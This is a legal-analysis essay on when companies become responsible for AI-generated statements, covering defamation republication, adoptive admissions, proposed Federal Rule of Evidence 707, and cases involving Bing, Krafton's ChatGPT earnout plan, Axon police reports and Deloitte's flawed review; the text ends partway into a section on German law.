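# When a Company Becomes Responsible for AI-Generated Statements as Its Own

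## What it means to make a machine's statement one's own

Companies increasingly show the public text written by generative AI, such as summaries above search results, chatbot answers on a shop's website, and passages in reports that the company signs. A generative AI model produces this text, called its *output*, by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Some outputs are false, and a false output can lead to a person losing a job or a firm losing customers. Whether the company is responsible for a false output depends largely on whether a court regards it as the company's own statement. Courts in the United States, Germany and Canada have begun to decide such cases, mostly by applying doctrines much older than the technology.

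In July 2023, Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in federal court in Maryland, in one of the first American lawsuits of this kind. Battle is an Air Force veteran who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and promotes himself as "the Aerospace Professor". According to his complaint, as described in Browning's *Libel by Chatbot?* (2026), a search for his name on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, produced a short biography at the top of the page. It listed his company, degrees and military service, followed by the word "However" and an eighteen-year prison sentence for seditious conspiracy. A different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, had received that sentence after trying to join the Taliban shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Browning, a retired Texas appellate judge, calls this "libel by juxtaposition" because each part of the biography was true of one of the two men, but the combination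 was false of the professor.

The biography appeared on Microsoft's page, but software had combined the two people's lives, and the Wikipedia article it linked to was about the convicted man. So it is not obvious whose statement it was that the professor had gone to prison.

The *deployer* is the company that presents an AI system's output to users, whether or not it built the model. The *provider* is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Microsoft was both in the Battle case. A dental practice that buys a chatbot for its website is only a deployer. *Adoption* means conduct by which a company takes on as its own a statement it did not compose. Several legal tests express this idea, and the oldest American ones come from defamation and evidence law.

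### Defamation and the people who repeat it

American courts often take their statement of defamation law from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Section 558, as reprinted by Yale Law Tech (2021), has four elements: a false and defamatory statement about someone else, an unprivileged publication of it to a third party, fault amounting at least to negligence, and harm, which the plaintiff does not have to prove separately for some kinds of statement. A statement is defamatory if it tends to lower a person in the eyes of the community or to deter others from dealing with them. Public officials and public figures must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, a standard called "actual malice" although it does not require spite.

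In defamation law, "publication" requires only one reader. *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh (2024), gives the example of an AI search summary that says something false about a person the reader is thinking of hiring. Showing the summary to that reader alone counts as publication. *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, a post on Volokh's law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that defamation law has always covered one-to-one writings such as personal letters. A chatbot's private answer to a single user can therefore count as publication.

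Under § 578, the republication rule, anyone who repeats defamatory matter "is subject to liability as if he had originally published it". In an example from The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?*, Don writes "Teresa alleges Paul committed armed robbery". Don's sentence is literally true, since Teresa did allege it. But if Paul committed no robbery, he can still sue Don, because the court tests whether the accusation is true, not whether someone made it. Without such a rule, anyone could safely spread a false charge by naming a person who had made it first.

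Expressing doubt about a statement while repeating it does not help much either. In *Martin v. Wilson Publishing Co.* (1985), the Rhode Island Supreme Court held that a newspaper could be liable for reporting a rumor that a local developer was behind a series of fires, even though the article warned that some residents were stretching the facts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* cites an official comment to § 578 that goes further, under which the repeater is liable even after expressly saying he does not believe the charge, a stronger disclaimer than "allegedly."

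The rule has exceptions. Don still has the ordinary defenses about fault, so he is generally not liable if Paul is a private person and Don reasonably believed Teresa. One privilege protects fair reports of trials and other government proceedings. Another protects some rumors that friends, relatives or employers pass on privately, as rumors, for good reason. Some courts also recognize a "neutral reportage" privilege for accurate, disinterested reports of serious charges that a responsible organization makes against a public figure, but most courts that have considered this privilege have rejected it. None of these exceptions gives a general right to repeat a falsehood to the public with a warning attached.

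The law is more lenient toward those who only distribute other people's words. Under § 581, a person who "only delivers or transmits" defamatory matter that a third person has published is liable only if he knows, or has reason to know, that it is defamatory. The standard example is a bookseller. Having "reason to know" means having information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact, so a complaint about a particular book can expose the bookseller to liability. A newspaper, as a republisher, is responsible for a story from the day it prints it, while a newsstand, as a distributor, is usually responsible only after someone has pointed out the problem.

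Newspapers have a narrower protection, the wire-service defense, which dates to the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933). In its usual modern form, it protects a publisher who took a story from a reputable news agency, did not know it was false, found nothing in it that should have raised doubts, and printed it without substantial change. The rationale is that a local paper is not negligent when it fails to re-report a trustworthy agency's story.

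A company that buys its outputs from an AI provider would have trouble meeting most of the conditions of the local paper's defense. Providers themselves warn that their models make mistakes, which doesn't fit the reputation for reliability that the defense assumes. A model also writes a new answer for each query, so there is often no earlier version to compare with the published one.

### Adoption in the law of evidence

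Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that its content is true. American federal courts generally exclude it. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) allows an opposing party's own statements, and subparagraph (B) extends this exception to a statement that "the party manifested that it adopted or believed to be true", known as an adoptive admission. If a manufacturer receives a consultant's memo that blames a fire on a faulty switch, and forwards the memo to its insurer as the explanation of the fire, an injured customer may be able to use the memo against the manufacturer, although nobody there wrote it. Courts infer adoption from conduct such as signing a document or relying on it.

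The republication rule determines whether a defendant is liable for defamation. The rule on adoptive admissions applies in any kind of case and determines only whether a statement can be used as evidence against a party, who can still dispute it. The rules also cover different conduct, so a person who repeats an accusation while declaring it false has republished it but not adopted it. Similarly, a company that prints "this may be wrong" beside an output might keep it from becoming an adoptive admission but still face a defamation suit over it. Adoption can also matter when nobody's reputation is at issue. For example, a model-written company report might state that the company's own brakes failed a safety test, and an injured driver might want the jury to read it.

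Lawyers sometimes conflate repeating a statement with adopting it. *Republication By Spreading Rumors or Reporting What Others Have Said*, a page by the law firm Virginia Defamation Lawyer, says liability for gossip depends largely on how far the speaker adopts the statement as her own. That is hard to reconcile with the comment to § 578 of the Restatement, under which a person who repeats a statement is liable even if she doesn't believe it. The Restatement is the safer guide to the general rule.

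### A statement with no earlier speaker

A defendant can republish a statement only if somebody else made it first, and with an AI output, often nobody has. For example, Wikipedia's article was about the convicted man, and the professor's own publicity was about the professor. As far as the complaint shows, the claim that they were the same person first appeared in Bing's biography. The model that produced the biography is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no state of mind that could count as negligence or actual malice.

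Evidence law has a similar gap. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so raw machine output may not be hearsay, and a party who "adopts" it would be adopting something that did not qualify as a statement under the rule until then.

In *When ChatGPT Lies*, Pope and Levine-Patton (2026) ask whether the platform, the user or no one has published a defamatory answer that a chatbot produced only because a user typed a prompt. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) lists the system's owner, developer and deployer as candidates.

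Responsibility is easier to assign when a person repeats the machine's statement. If a journalist copies a chatbot's false claim into an article, the journalist has plainly published it. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) notes that suits against people who repeat such claims fit traditional doctrine more naturally than suits against the AI company. It adds that even in those suits, courts have yet to settle what counts as negligence or actual malice in relying on a model. The case is harder when a company's system shows the output directly to the public, and it can be interpreted in three ways.

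Volokh regards the output as the company's own speech from the start. A traditional search snippet quotes an existing website, but an AI program composes its text, so a lawsuit over that text concerns information the company itself provided. Volokh therefore thinks Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for content others supply, would not apply. The company selects the training data, adjusts the model with human feedback and builds in safeguards, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets an editorial line. Browning makes the same comparison. A Munich court has likewise treated Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, as Google's own statements.

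If this is right, the company is the original speaker, so the dispute is about fault rather than adoption. Volokh accepts that many invented claims would not meet the actual-malice standard, but thinks this may change once the victim has alerted the company and the same falsehood appears again. The argument is weakest on control, because nobody at the company chose the particular sentence, and Volokh concedes that some of what these programs generate was never in their makers' minds.

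The opposing view is that the company passes on content that comes from elsewhere. If a court accepted this view, the company would come closer to Section 230's protection. Volokh rejects it but grants that a model's output is in some measure derivative of what other people wrote, because the model draws on word patterns in its training data. Volokh replies that human writers, too, rely almost exclusively on existing words. Purnell (2025), in *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law*, describes the developers' choices of data, tuning and guardrails as expressive decisions, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the content is someone else's.

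It is also unclear who else would have provided the false sentence about the professor. The people who wrote the source pages did not write it, and the user who typed in a name did not supply a criminal record. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib 2024) points out more generally that people prompt a model to get something they have not already thought of. Outside Section 230, identifying a third-party source would still leave open whether the company was a republisher under § 578 or only a distributor under § 581.

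Dan Burk, a legal scholar, argues in "Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker" (2024) that AI outputs have no speaker at all. He places them in roughly the category of "asemic" writing, which looks like text but carries no meaning. The reader supplies all the meaning, as when someone sees a shape in the clouds. Grimmelmann's course notes, *AI and Defamation*, call the article "the most pungent argument" that such outputs are not even meaningful enough to defame. Burk considers each possible speaker in a passage quoted in *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025). The machine has no awareness or intent. The user causes the text but does not create it, because its wording is largely unanticipated. The designer or deployer is also unlikely to be a speaker, since it does not know the details of any particular response.

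Burk's argument explains why an output might begin as nobody's statement. Atkinson and colleagues explain more clearly how it could later become somebody's, by separating generating an output from using it. In their comparison, making black cloth expresses nothing, but wearing a strip of it as an armband to protest a war does. They apply this distinction to people who use outputs in their own communication, and it extends naturally to a company that signs a model-written report. It is less clear what would count as "use" when a search summary appears without any employee reading it first.

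Atkinson and colleagues write about constitutional free speech, as does Salib, who holds that when an AI system outputs text "no one thereby communicates", or at least no one with First Amendment rights. Both positions leave room for a person defamed by an output to have a remedy. Volokh replies to the cloud comparison that developers design their models to generate content that humans understand, and refine them to encourage some kinds of content and inhibit others. He answers critics who argue that an output makes no factual claim because an algorithm merely predicted the next word by saying that libel law asks whether the words would reasonably appear to state facts, and that companies promote their models as reliable sources of fact. A company that advertises its model's bar exam results cannot easily argue in court that the model's answers are meaningless. Atkinson and colleagues observe,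 however, that no large AI company has claimed its models' outputs as its own speech, and that the companies expressly disclaim them.

Most of this debate concerns companies that are both provider and deployer. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, ask about the liability of both model creators and deployers, and the arguments change when these are different firms. Volokh's comparison with a publisher rests largely on choices about training data and safeguards, which the provider makes and the dental practice that bought its chatbot mostly does not. The provider is a real third party whose system composed the answer, so the idea that the practice merely passes on someone else's content is more plausible than it is for Microsoft. But patients read the answer on the practice's own website and may not know that another company is involved.

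## Adopting a document by using or signing it

A dental practice that buys a chatbot does not write the chatbot's answers and may never read them. American evidence law has long dealt with parties in a similar position, who used another person's document and later had an opponent rely on it against them in court. The decisions on these "adoptive admissions" mostly concern paper documents, such as appraisals, newspaper reprints and committee reports, but they give a fair idea of what kind of use counts as adopting a document.

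The party offering the document as evidence must ordinarily show that the opponent knew what it said and accepted it by words, conduct or silence. Words are the simplest case, as when a manager writes "I agree with the attached". Conduct includes sending the document to someone who has asked for the facts, or carrying out what it recommends. Acceptance is harder to show from silence, because people ignore statements for many reasons. The official note to Rule 801 bases inferring acceptance from silence on probable human behavior, since a person would normally protest a false statement made in his presence. Where silence is the only sign of acceptance, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, therefore looks for evidence that the party heard, understood and acceded to the statement.

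In the Ninth Circuit, the judge needs to find only that a reasonable jury could conclude that adoption took place, and the jury then weighs the evidence. That threshold may rise. In May 2026, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts amendments to the rules, voted to seek public comment on a sentence that would generally require proof of such preliminary facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Furman (2026), the committee's chair, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that some courts have wrongly applied the lower standard to requirements of admissibility. Adoption could be one of the requirements affected.

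### Possession and use

John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise on evidence American courts still cite, observed that a party who uses someone else's document often approves its statements as correct. Merely having the document is much weaker evidence of approval, since people keep letters they disagree with and papers they have never opened.

Courts use a test called "possession plus", under which a person adopts a document only if something beyond possession ties them to it. *Telephone receipts possessed by defendant but not linked to him* (Russ, 2007) summarizes *United States v. Ramirez*, a drug prosecution in which the defendant had the receipts but nothing else tied him to them. The Tenth Circuit held that he had not adopted their contents. In another drug prosecution, *United States v. Ospina* (1984), the defendant had business cards with the place of a drug transfer written on the back.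 The Ninth Circuit admitted the cards because he had also gone to that address to collect the cocaine.

A company can adopt newspaper articles as its own statements by handing them out. Protective Apparel Corporation of America and its affiliates, which sold security equipment, recruited the owner of a small electronics business in the Oklahoma City area as a distributor. He died of a stab wound when their defective protective clothing failed during a public demonstration. His widow, Marilyn Wagstaff, sued for wrongful death and fraud, claiming that the companies knew the distributorship could not succeed. Her evidence included reprinted newspaper articles that the companies had given him, which she said inflated their financial position.

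In *Wagstaff v. Protective Apparel Corporation of America*, McKay (1985) held for the Tenth Circuit that the trial judge was wrong to exclude reprinted articles as hearsay. By reprinting the articles and distributing them to people with whom they did business, the sellers had "unequivocally manifested" their adoption of the inflated statements. The sellers argued that the dealer received the reprints only after signing the contract. The court answered that the record did not clearly show this, and that the reprints would be relevant to the fraud claim either way. Wagstaff won a new trial on punitive damages. The court's reasoning on adoption takes up a single paragraph and does not depend on whether anyone at the company had checked the articles.

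A party can adopt a document by acting on it, even without showing it to anyone. Hugh Pilgrim, an environmental analyst at Tufts University, complained that his supervisor had discriminated against him. A committee of three faculty members investigated and reported to the university's president, Jean Mayer. Mayer refused to give Pilgrim a copy of the report but carried out its main recommendations, including relieving the supervisor of all supervisory duties. Aldrich (1997), in *Pilgrim v. Tufts University*, reasoned for the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, that Mayer would not have taken such a serious step without accepting the report's conclusions as true. Because Mayer acted "without disclaimer", Tufts had adopted the report, but only as far as he had accepted it and acted on it.

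Tufts's adoption of the report let the court consider it, but Pilgrim still lost because the report gave his claim little support. The committee had found no substantive evidence that the supervisor intended to discriminate, and thought a clash of personalities was a plausible explanation. One committee member had allegedly told Pilgrim privately that race was a factor. That remark would have helped him far more, but the court treated it as hearsay against Tufts.

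### An envelope nobody opened

Mayer must have known what the committee recommended. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit decided whether a party can adopt a document he says he never read. His situation is the closest to that of a company whose software answers the public unsupervised.

Mike Tsachres owned Transbay Auto Service, which ran a gas station in San Francisco on land belonging to Chevron. Chevron decided to sell the land and offered it to Transbay for $2.375 million. Tsachres accepted under protest, and Transbay later sued under a federal statute that requires such an offer to approach fair market value. In the meantime, he needed a loan. One bank commissioned an appraisal, which valued the station at $2.52 million, then turned him down and gave him a copy. The chairman of the next bank told him to bring whatever he had, so he handed over an envelope with the appraisal inside. Three days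 later he had the final paperwork for a loan of $1.782 million.

The appraisal was awkward for Tsachres at trial because it suggested that Chevron had asked for less than the station was worth. He testified that he had never reviewed it, although he had said in an earlier deposition that he had seen a copy. The trial judge excluded it, and the jury awarded Transbay $495,000 for overpaying. Judge Tallman's majority opinion in *Transbay Auto Service v. Chevron USA* (2015) reversed and ordered a new trial. It held that a party who uses a document to accomplish an objective adopts its contents, even if he has not reviewed them and even if the recipient never relies on the document.

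Earlier cases involved people who knew what they were passing on. In one, an employee pasted a colleague's memorandum into her own email and added an endorsement. In another, the drug company Upjohn submitted an outside doctor's study to the Food and Drug Administration to win approval for a drug. Tallman thought it made no difference whether someone had read the document. He compared this to fraud, where a borrower who deliberately avoids learning that a loan application is false can still be guilty. The opinion makes an exception for a "mere messenger" who forwards a document on someone else's behalf. Tsachres was not a mere messenger, because he wanted the loan and the appraisal might help him get it.

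Judge Lawrence Piersol dissented, mainly because the trial judge had followed the law as it stood at the time. He also objected to the comparison with fraud. In a criminal case the jury decides whether the defendant's ignorance was deliberate, whereas under the majority's rule using the document is enough to establish adoption. His criticism is reasonable, since people also leave documents unread because they are busy. But the majority softened its rule in practice by leaving the new jury to decide whether Tsachres had adopted the valuation.

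### When the document comes from a machine

Unlike the appraisal, an AI output raises the question of whether the hearsay rule applies at all. internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* (2025) describes *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, in which a policyholder sued an insurer for refusing a claim. The insurer offered as evidence a "wind verification report" from a system that combined storm models with AI, radar data and real-world observations. The policyholder objected that the report was hearsay.

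Such an objection is hard to make because the federal definition of hearsay covers only human speakers, as Pace Haub Law notes. California courts have likewise consistently held that machines cannot make statements, so the hearsay rule often does not apply to machine output, according to Daily Journal's *AI-Generated Evidence in California Courts*. Furman's practical reason is that the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Courts can therefore admit a radar trace or a phone company's automatic log without asking whether anyone adopted it.

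Adoption could not have helped State Farm in any case, because a party cannot use the rule to introduce documents in its own favor. If the report had shown strong winds on the day of the damage, the policyholder could have argued that State Farm adopted it by using it to assess the claim, much as Tsachres used the appraisal to seek a loan.

The rule that machines make no statements fits instruments such as thermometers better than it fits language models, because a chatbot's answer may repeat something a person wrote on a web page. An opponent can argue that the person's assertion is still hearsay when a machine repeats it. The same argument could apply to the "real-world observations" in a wind report, if people made them.

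A party who can show adoption gains something even where raw machine output would be admissible. A party who offers output as machine data generally has to show that the system works. Federal Rule 901(b)(9), for example, calls for evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result". An opposing party's own statement needs no such proof, on the theory that a party can hardly complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, and is free to explain in court why it made the statement. Adoption also brings in the human assertions inside the document, as it did with the journalists' claims in *Wagstaff*. Perhaps most importantly, the jury hears an assertion by the defendant, for example that a carmaker told its regulator that the brakes fail in the cold, rather than a program's calculation with an uncertain error rate.

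Adoption is easy to find where someone at the company chose the output and used it. A carmaker that sends a model-written safety summary to its regulator is doing what Upjohn did with the doctor's study. Adoption is harder to find for the chatbot on the dental practice's website. *Transbay* helps a plaintiff because it does not require the party to have read the document, and a practice that uses a chatbot to attract patients has too much interest in the answers to be a mere messenger. But Tsachres delivered one finished document whose general nature he knew, while the practice turned on a system before the answer existed. None of the decisions above involved text that was unwritten when the party acted.

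Under the official note to Rule 801, a party can sometimes adopt a statement without knowing its contents, for example by saying "X is a reliable person and knows what he is talking about". A company comes close to vouching for its assistant in advance if it advertises it as a dependable source of facts, but not if it tells every user to check the answers. In the latter case, the company could point to the words "without disclaimer" in *Pilgrim*.

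### Proposed Rule 707

If the hearsay rule does not screen machine output, something else has to. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended seeking public comment on a new Rule 707 for this purpose. The committee was worried about AI output being used in place of expert testimony, with no expert on the witness stand. Rule 702 requires judges to check the reliability of expert testimony, but it does not clearly apply when a technician runs a program and prints the answer.

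The original draft required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert witness to meet Rule 702's requirements if it would have counted as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Meeting Agenda*, 2026), the committee rewrote it.

The May 2026 draft rule, which Furman sets out in full, applies to "a product of artificial intelligence" offered without an expert. The party offering it must establish that it will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. This ordinarily requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances" the court may accept other proof, such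 as convincing validation tests. The party must give reasonable notice, and the rule does not apply to facts that a court may accept without proof. The draft defines AI, in words from a 2020 statute, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set.

The redraft is not in force and has no effective date. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to send it out for a second round of comment and to consult technical experts first. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the Standing Committee, which oversees that committee, returned the rule for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible effective date more than three years away. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a coalition of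 corporations and defense lawyers, describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

A few commenters thought the committee should wait because courts are not yet seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, among others, replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

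The redraft contains no exception for output that the opposing party has adopted. If an injured driver offered the carmaker's own AI-written brake analysis as evidence, the carmaker might object that the driver must first prove the AI output reliable. The driver's best reply would be that the evidence is what the carmaker told its regulator, whatever software drafted it. That reply seems right in principle, since a company that relied on an analysis is poorly placed to demand proof that it was sound, but the redraft does not settle the point.

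### A chief executive and a chatbot's plan

A March 2026 Delaware case looks at first like adoption by conduct. Krafton, a South Korean video game company, had bought Unknown Worlds Entertainment, the studio behind *Subnautica*. The deal included an earnout, an additional payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's later results. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, came to regret the terms and asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying.

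Stites & Harbison's *Buyer's Use of AI Backfires* quotes a part of the strategy the chatbot supplied that called for a "two handed" approach, with the legal and finance teams playing hardball while others offered support and incentives. Krafton then followed the plan. It locked the studio's key employees out of its publishing platform, sent termination notices to the founders and the chief executive, put its own representatives on the studio's board, and appointed a new chief executive from another subsidiary. A representative of the former shareholders sued.

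After a trial in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the shareholders on the ground of breach of contract. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, explains that Krafton broke the purchase agreement by dismissing the key employees without valid cause and taking over operational control that the agreement left with them. The court reinstated the studio's chief executive and, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026), extended the earnout period by 258 days to make up for the lost time.

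Adoption is a rule of evidence, so it could not have been the ground of liability, and the shareholders did not need it to use the chats. Kim's prompts were his own words. The chatbot's replies mattered because of their effect on him, and a statement offered to show its effect on a reader is not hearsay, since nobody is asking the court to believe it. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Reinstates CEO After AI-Aided Earnout Takeover* (2026) says that the court cited extensive AI-generated evidence in finding that Krafton's stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. The chats were useful in the same way as a consultant's memo on how to carry out the dismissals would be.

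Such a plan also contained little to adopt, because advice such as "Lock them out of the platform" is neither true nor false. Adoption would have mattered if the chatbot had asserted a fact, for instance that the founders had done nothing to justify dismissal, and Krafton had acted on it. Even then, under the reasoning in *Pilgrim*, Krafton would have adopted only the parts it accepted and acted on.

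The more immediate lesson for companies may be about secrecy. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's direct use of AI tools may not be protected by attorney-client privilege if it does not involve legal advice from counsel, so an opponent may be able to obtain the prompts as evidence.

### Signing the draft

In all these cases a court has to infer acceptance from what someone did, but a signature usually makes that inference unnecessary. Witnesses sign affidavits drafted by lawyers and interview write-ups prepared by insurance investigators, and they cannot later disown the text on the ground that someone else wrote it. The federal statute that gives criminal defendants access to witnesses' earlier statements similarly covers a written statement that the witness made and "signed or otherwise adopted or approved".

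Police forces now apply this practice to AI drafts. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, introduced Draft One in 2024. The software uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. In Axon's standard acknowledgment, officers confirm that the software generated the report from a recording, that they have made the necessary edits, and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy.

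Signing a document makes the signer responsible for it but does not guarantee that the signer read it carefully. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told local police in September 2024 that they would not accept reports written with AI assistance. They described an otherwise excellent draft that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene, an error that a reviewing officer could easily miss. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One, an AI tool for writing police reports, did not keep its original drafts. If a signed report turned out to be wrong, a defense lawyer could not tell whether the software or the officer had introduced the error, and an officer caught in a false statement could blame the software.

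California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 1, 2026, addresses both problems. A report that an officer wrote wholly or partly with AI must say so and identify the program. The officer must sign it to verify that he or she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. Under the statute, a draft does not constitute the officer's statement, but the official report can. The law thus makes the signature the moment of adoption. A lawyer who finds an error in the unsigned draft cannot present it as the officer's account, but the officer is responsible for everything in the signed report, even sentences he or she only skimmed.

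Companies sign reports too, usually by putting their name on the cover. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian arm delivered a review to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations under a contract worth about A$440,000. The review examined the IT system that automatically penalizes people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations. The department published it in mid-2025 under Deloitte's name, with no mention of generative AI.

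Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book that did not exist. He also found an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment and more references to nonexistent academic works. In early October 2025 the department posted a corrected version that removed the false quotation and references and disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect and agreed to repay the last installment of its fee.

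No court was involved, and the consequences were contractual. Deloitte treated the false references as its own statements, correcting them in its report and giving up part of its payment, although OpenAI's model had probably written them. Rudge objected that the corrections did not go far enough. The new version often replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had never been based on any particular source.

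The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. If an American court applied the reasoning in *Pilgrim*, that position would be risky, because a department that carries out the recommendations, knowing how the report was written, may also adopt the findings behind them.

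## Answering for other people's words: notices, links and search suggestions

A company can display someone else's words without signing them or acting on them. Customers write on a tavern's walls, businesses link to newspaper articles, and search engines list other people's pages. Courts and regulators were deciding when a company must answer for such words long before generative AI.

### Writing on a wall

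On the evening of May 4, 1950, a stranger telephoned a married woman in California and asked to visit her. He eventually told her that he had found her number on the wall of the men's toilet in a tavern, where somebody had written that she had illicit affairs and that callers should "ask for Isabelle". Her husband called the tavern and gave the bartender thirty minutes to remove the writing. The bartender said that he was busy and alone and would do it when he got around to it. The writing was still there when the husband arrived with a constable.

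In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a woman sued a tavern's owners over words an unknown person had written there. The trial judge ended the case after she presented her evidence, but the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Because nobody knew who had written the words, she had to show that the owners had adopted or republished them. The court held that owners republish a libel if they know about it and leave it in place after a reasonable opportunity to remove it. These owners had not known about the writing themselves, but the law attributes to an employer what an employee learns on the job, and the bartender was in charge that evening. He had not heard the exact words, but the court thought he had heard enough to be obliged to look. A jury had to decide whether he had then waited too long.

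The court relied on *Byrne v. Deane* (1937), an English case about a verse posted in a golf club. The verse hinted that a member had told the police about the club's illegal gambling machines. Lord Justice Greene asked whether, by leaving the words up, a defendant had "really made himself responsible" for their continued presence. The club's proprietors won in the end because it is not defamatory to say that someone reported a crime, but the California judges overlooked this outcome.

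Section 577(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts later stated the rule in general terms. A person is liable for the continued publication of defamatory matter if he knows it is on land or objects under his control and "intentionally and unreasonably" fails to remove it. The word "unreasonably" allows for writing that is hard to remove.

Courts have not applied the rule to every message on a wall. In *Scott v. Hull* (1970), an Ohio appeals court refused to hold owners liable for graffiti on the outside of their building, partly because they had not invited passers-by to read it. But in *Tacket v. General Motors* (1987), the Seventh Circuit let a jury decide whether the carmaker had adopted an insulting sign about a manager that stayed on a wall inside its plant for months.

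Like the tavern, a company that shows outputs to its customers controls the place where the words appear and invites people in to read them. But writing on a wall stays the same until somebody removes it, whereas a chatbot may word its answer differently for the next user. A company that learns of one false answer would have to change its system to keep the claim from coming back. That may be easy if it only has to block a name, but difficult if the error can take many forms.

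### Links on a company's website

In August 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on company websites. Part of it covers pages that a company links to but did not write. The guidance was an early official attempt to describe how a company can adopt someone else's online statements as its own.

The SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids materially false statements in connection with buying or selling securities. Under the guidance, someone else's web page can count as the company's statement for this purpose if the company involved itself in preparing the information before publication ("entanglement"), or explicitly or implicitly endorsed or approved it afterwards ("adoption").

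Explicit approval is easy to recognize, so the SEC concentrated on implied approval. It asked whether the link's context and the linked information together create a reasonable inference that the company has approved or endorsed what the page contains. It named three factors, without claiming that the list was complete:

- the context of the link, meaning what the company writes about it and what its placement implies;
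- the risk of confusion, including any precautions the company takes so that investors do not mistake the source;
- the presentation of the link, including its graphics and the layout of the screen.

The SEC assumed that when a company links to a page, it at least thinks the page may interest its visitors. That alone does not amount to endorsement, but the inference of endorsement grows stronger as the company's choice of links becomes more selective. A media page that links to recent articles about the company, favorable and unfavorable, may need no more explanation than the title "Recent News Articles". A link to a single article that praises the management calls for an explanation of the source and the reason for the link. The audience matters too. A detergent maker that links to a clothing-care site from a page for customers is in a different position from a company that links to an analyst's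 report from its page for investors.

Warnings give a company only limited protection. Companies can use "exit notices", screens that tell visitors they are leaving the company's site. The SEC did not think that using one absolved a company, or that omitting one automatically proved that the company had adopted the linked content. If a company links to a report by the only analyst who is optimistic about it and does not mention the others, who are all pessimistic, even an exit notice or an explanation may not prevent the inference that it endorses the report. A disclaimer alone also does not protect a company that knowingly or recklessly links to a page containing falsehoods or misleading claims that matter to investors. The SEC feared that unscrupulous companies would otherwise use disclaimers to avoid liability.

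It also advised companies to label summaries on their websites and link to the fuller information, since investors who do not know they are reading a summary may not realize how much it leaves out. The advice covered summaries of a company's own information, but it makes equal sense for a machine's summary of other people's pages.

The SEC's distinction between entanglement and adoption separates the companies in an AI system fairly well. A provider that trains and adjusts a model is involved before any output exists, which looks like entanglement. The dental practice that bought its chatbot did none of that work, so a court would have to ask whether the practice adopted the answers. On selectivity, one AI answer at the top of a page is closer to the single analyst's report than to the list of news articles, because the reader gets one account instead of several. The comparison is imperfect,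 though. An investor can infer approval from a company's choice of a report because somebody at the company presumably read it, but nobody at the company reads an AI answer before it appears. Displaying the answer is therefore better evidence of the company's confidence in the system than of its opinion of a particular sentence.

The guidance also has a narrower purpose than defamation law. Rule 10b-5 requires proof that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless, while a private person defamed by an output ordinarily needs to prove only negligence. The SEC's approach also left companies with some uncertainty. The Bond Market Association and the investment firm Fidelity had criticized an earlier version for depending so heavily on the facts of each case.

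### Search suggestions and search results in Germany

German courts ask a similar question under the name *Zu-eigen-machen*, literally "making one's own". A website operator is responsible for other people's content as its own if a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the operator has visibly taken responsibility for it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, has applied this test to several kinds of website.

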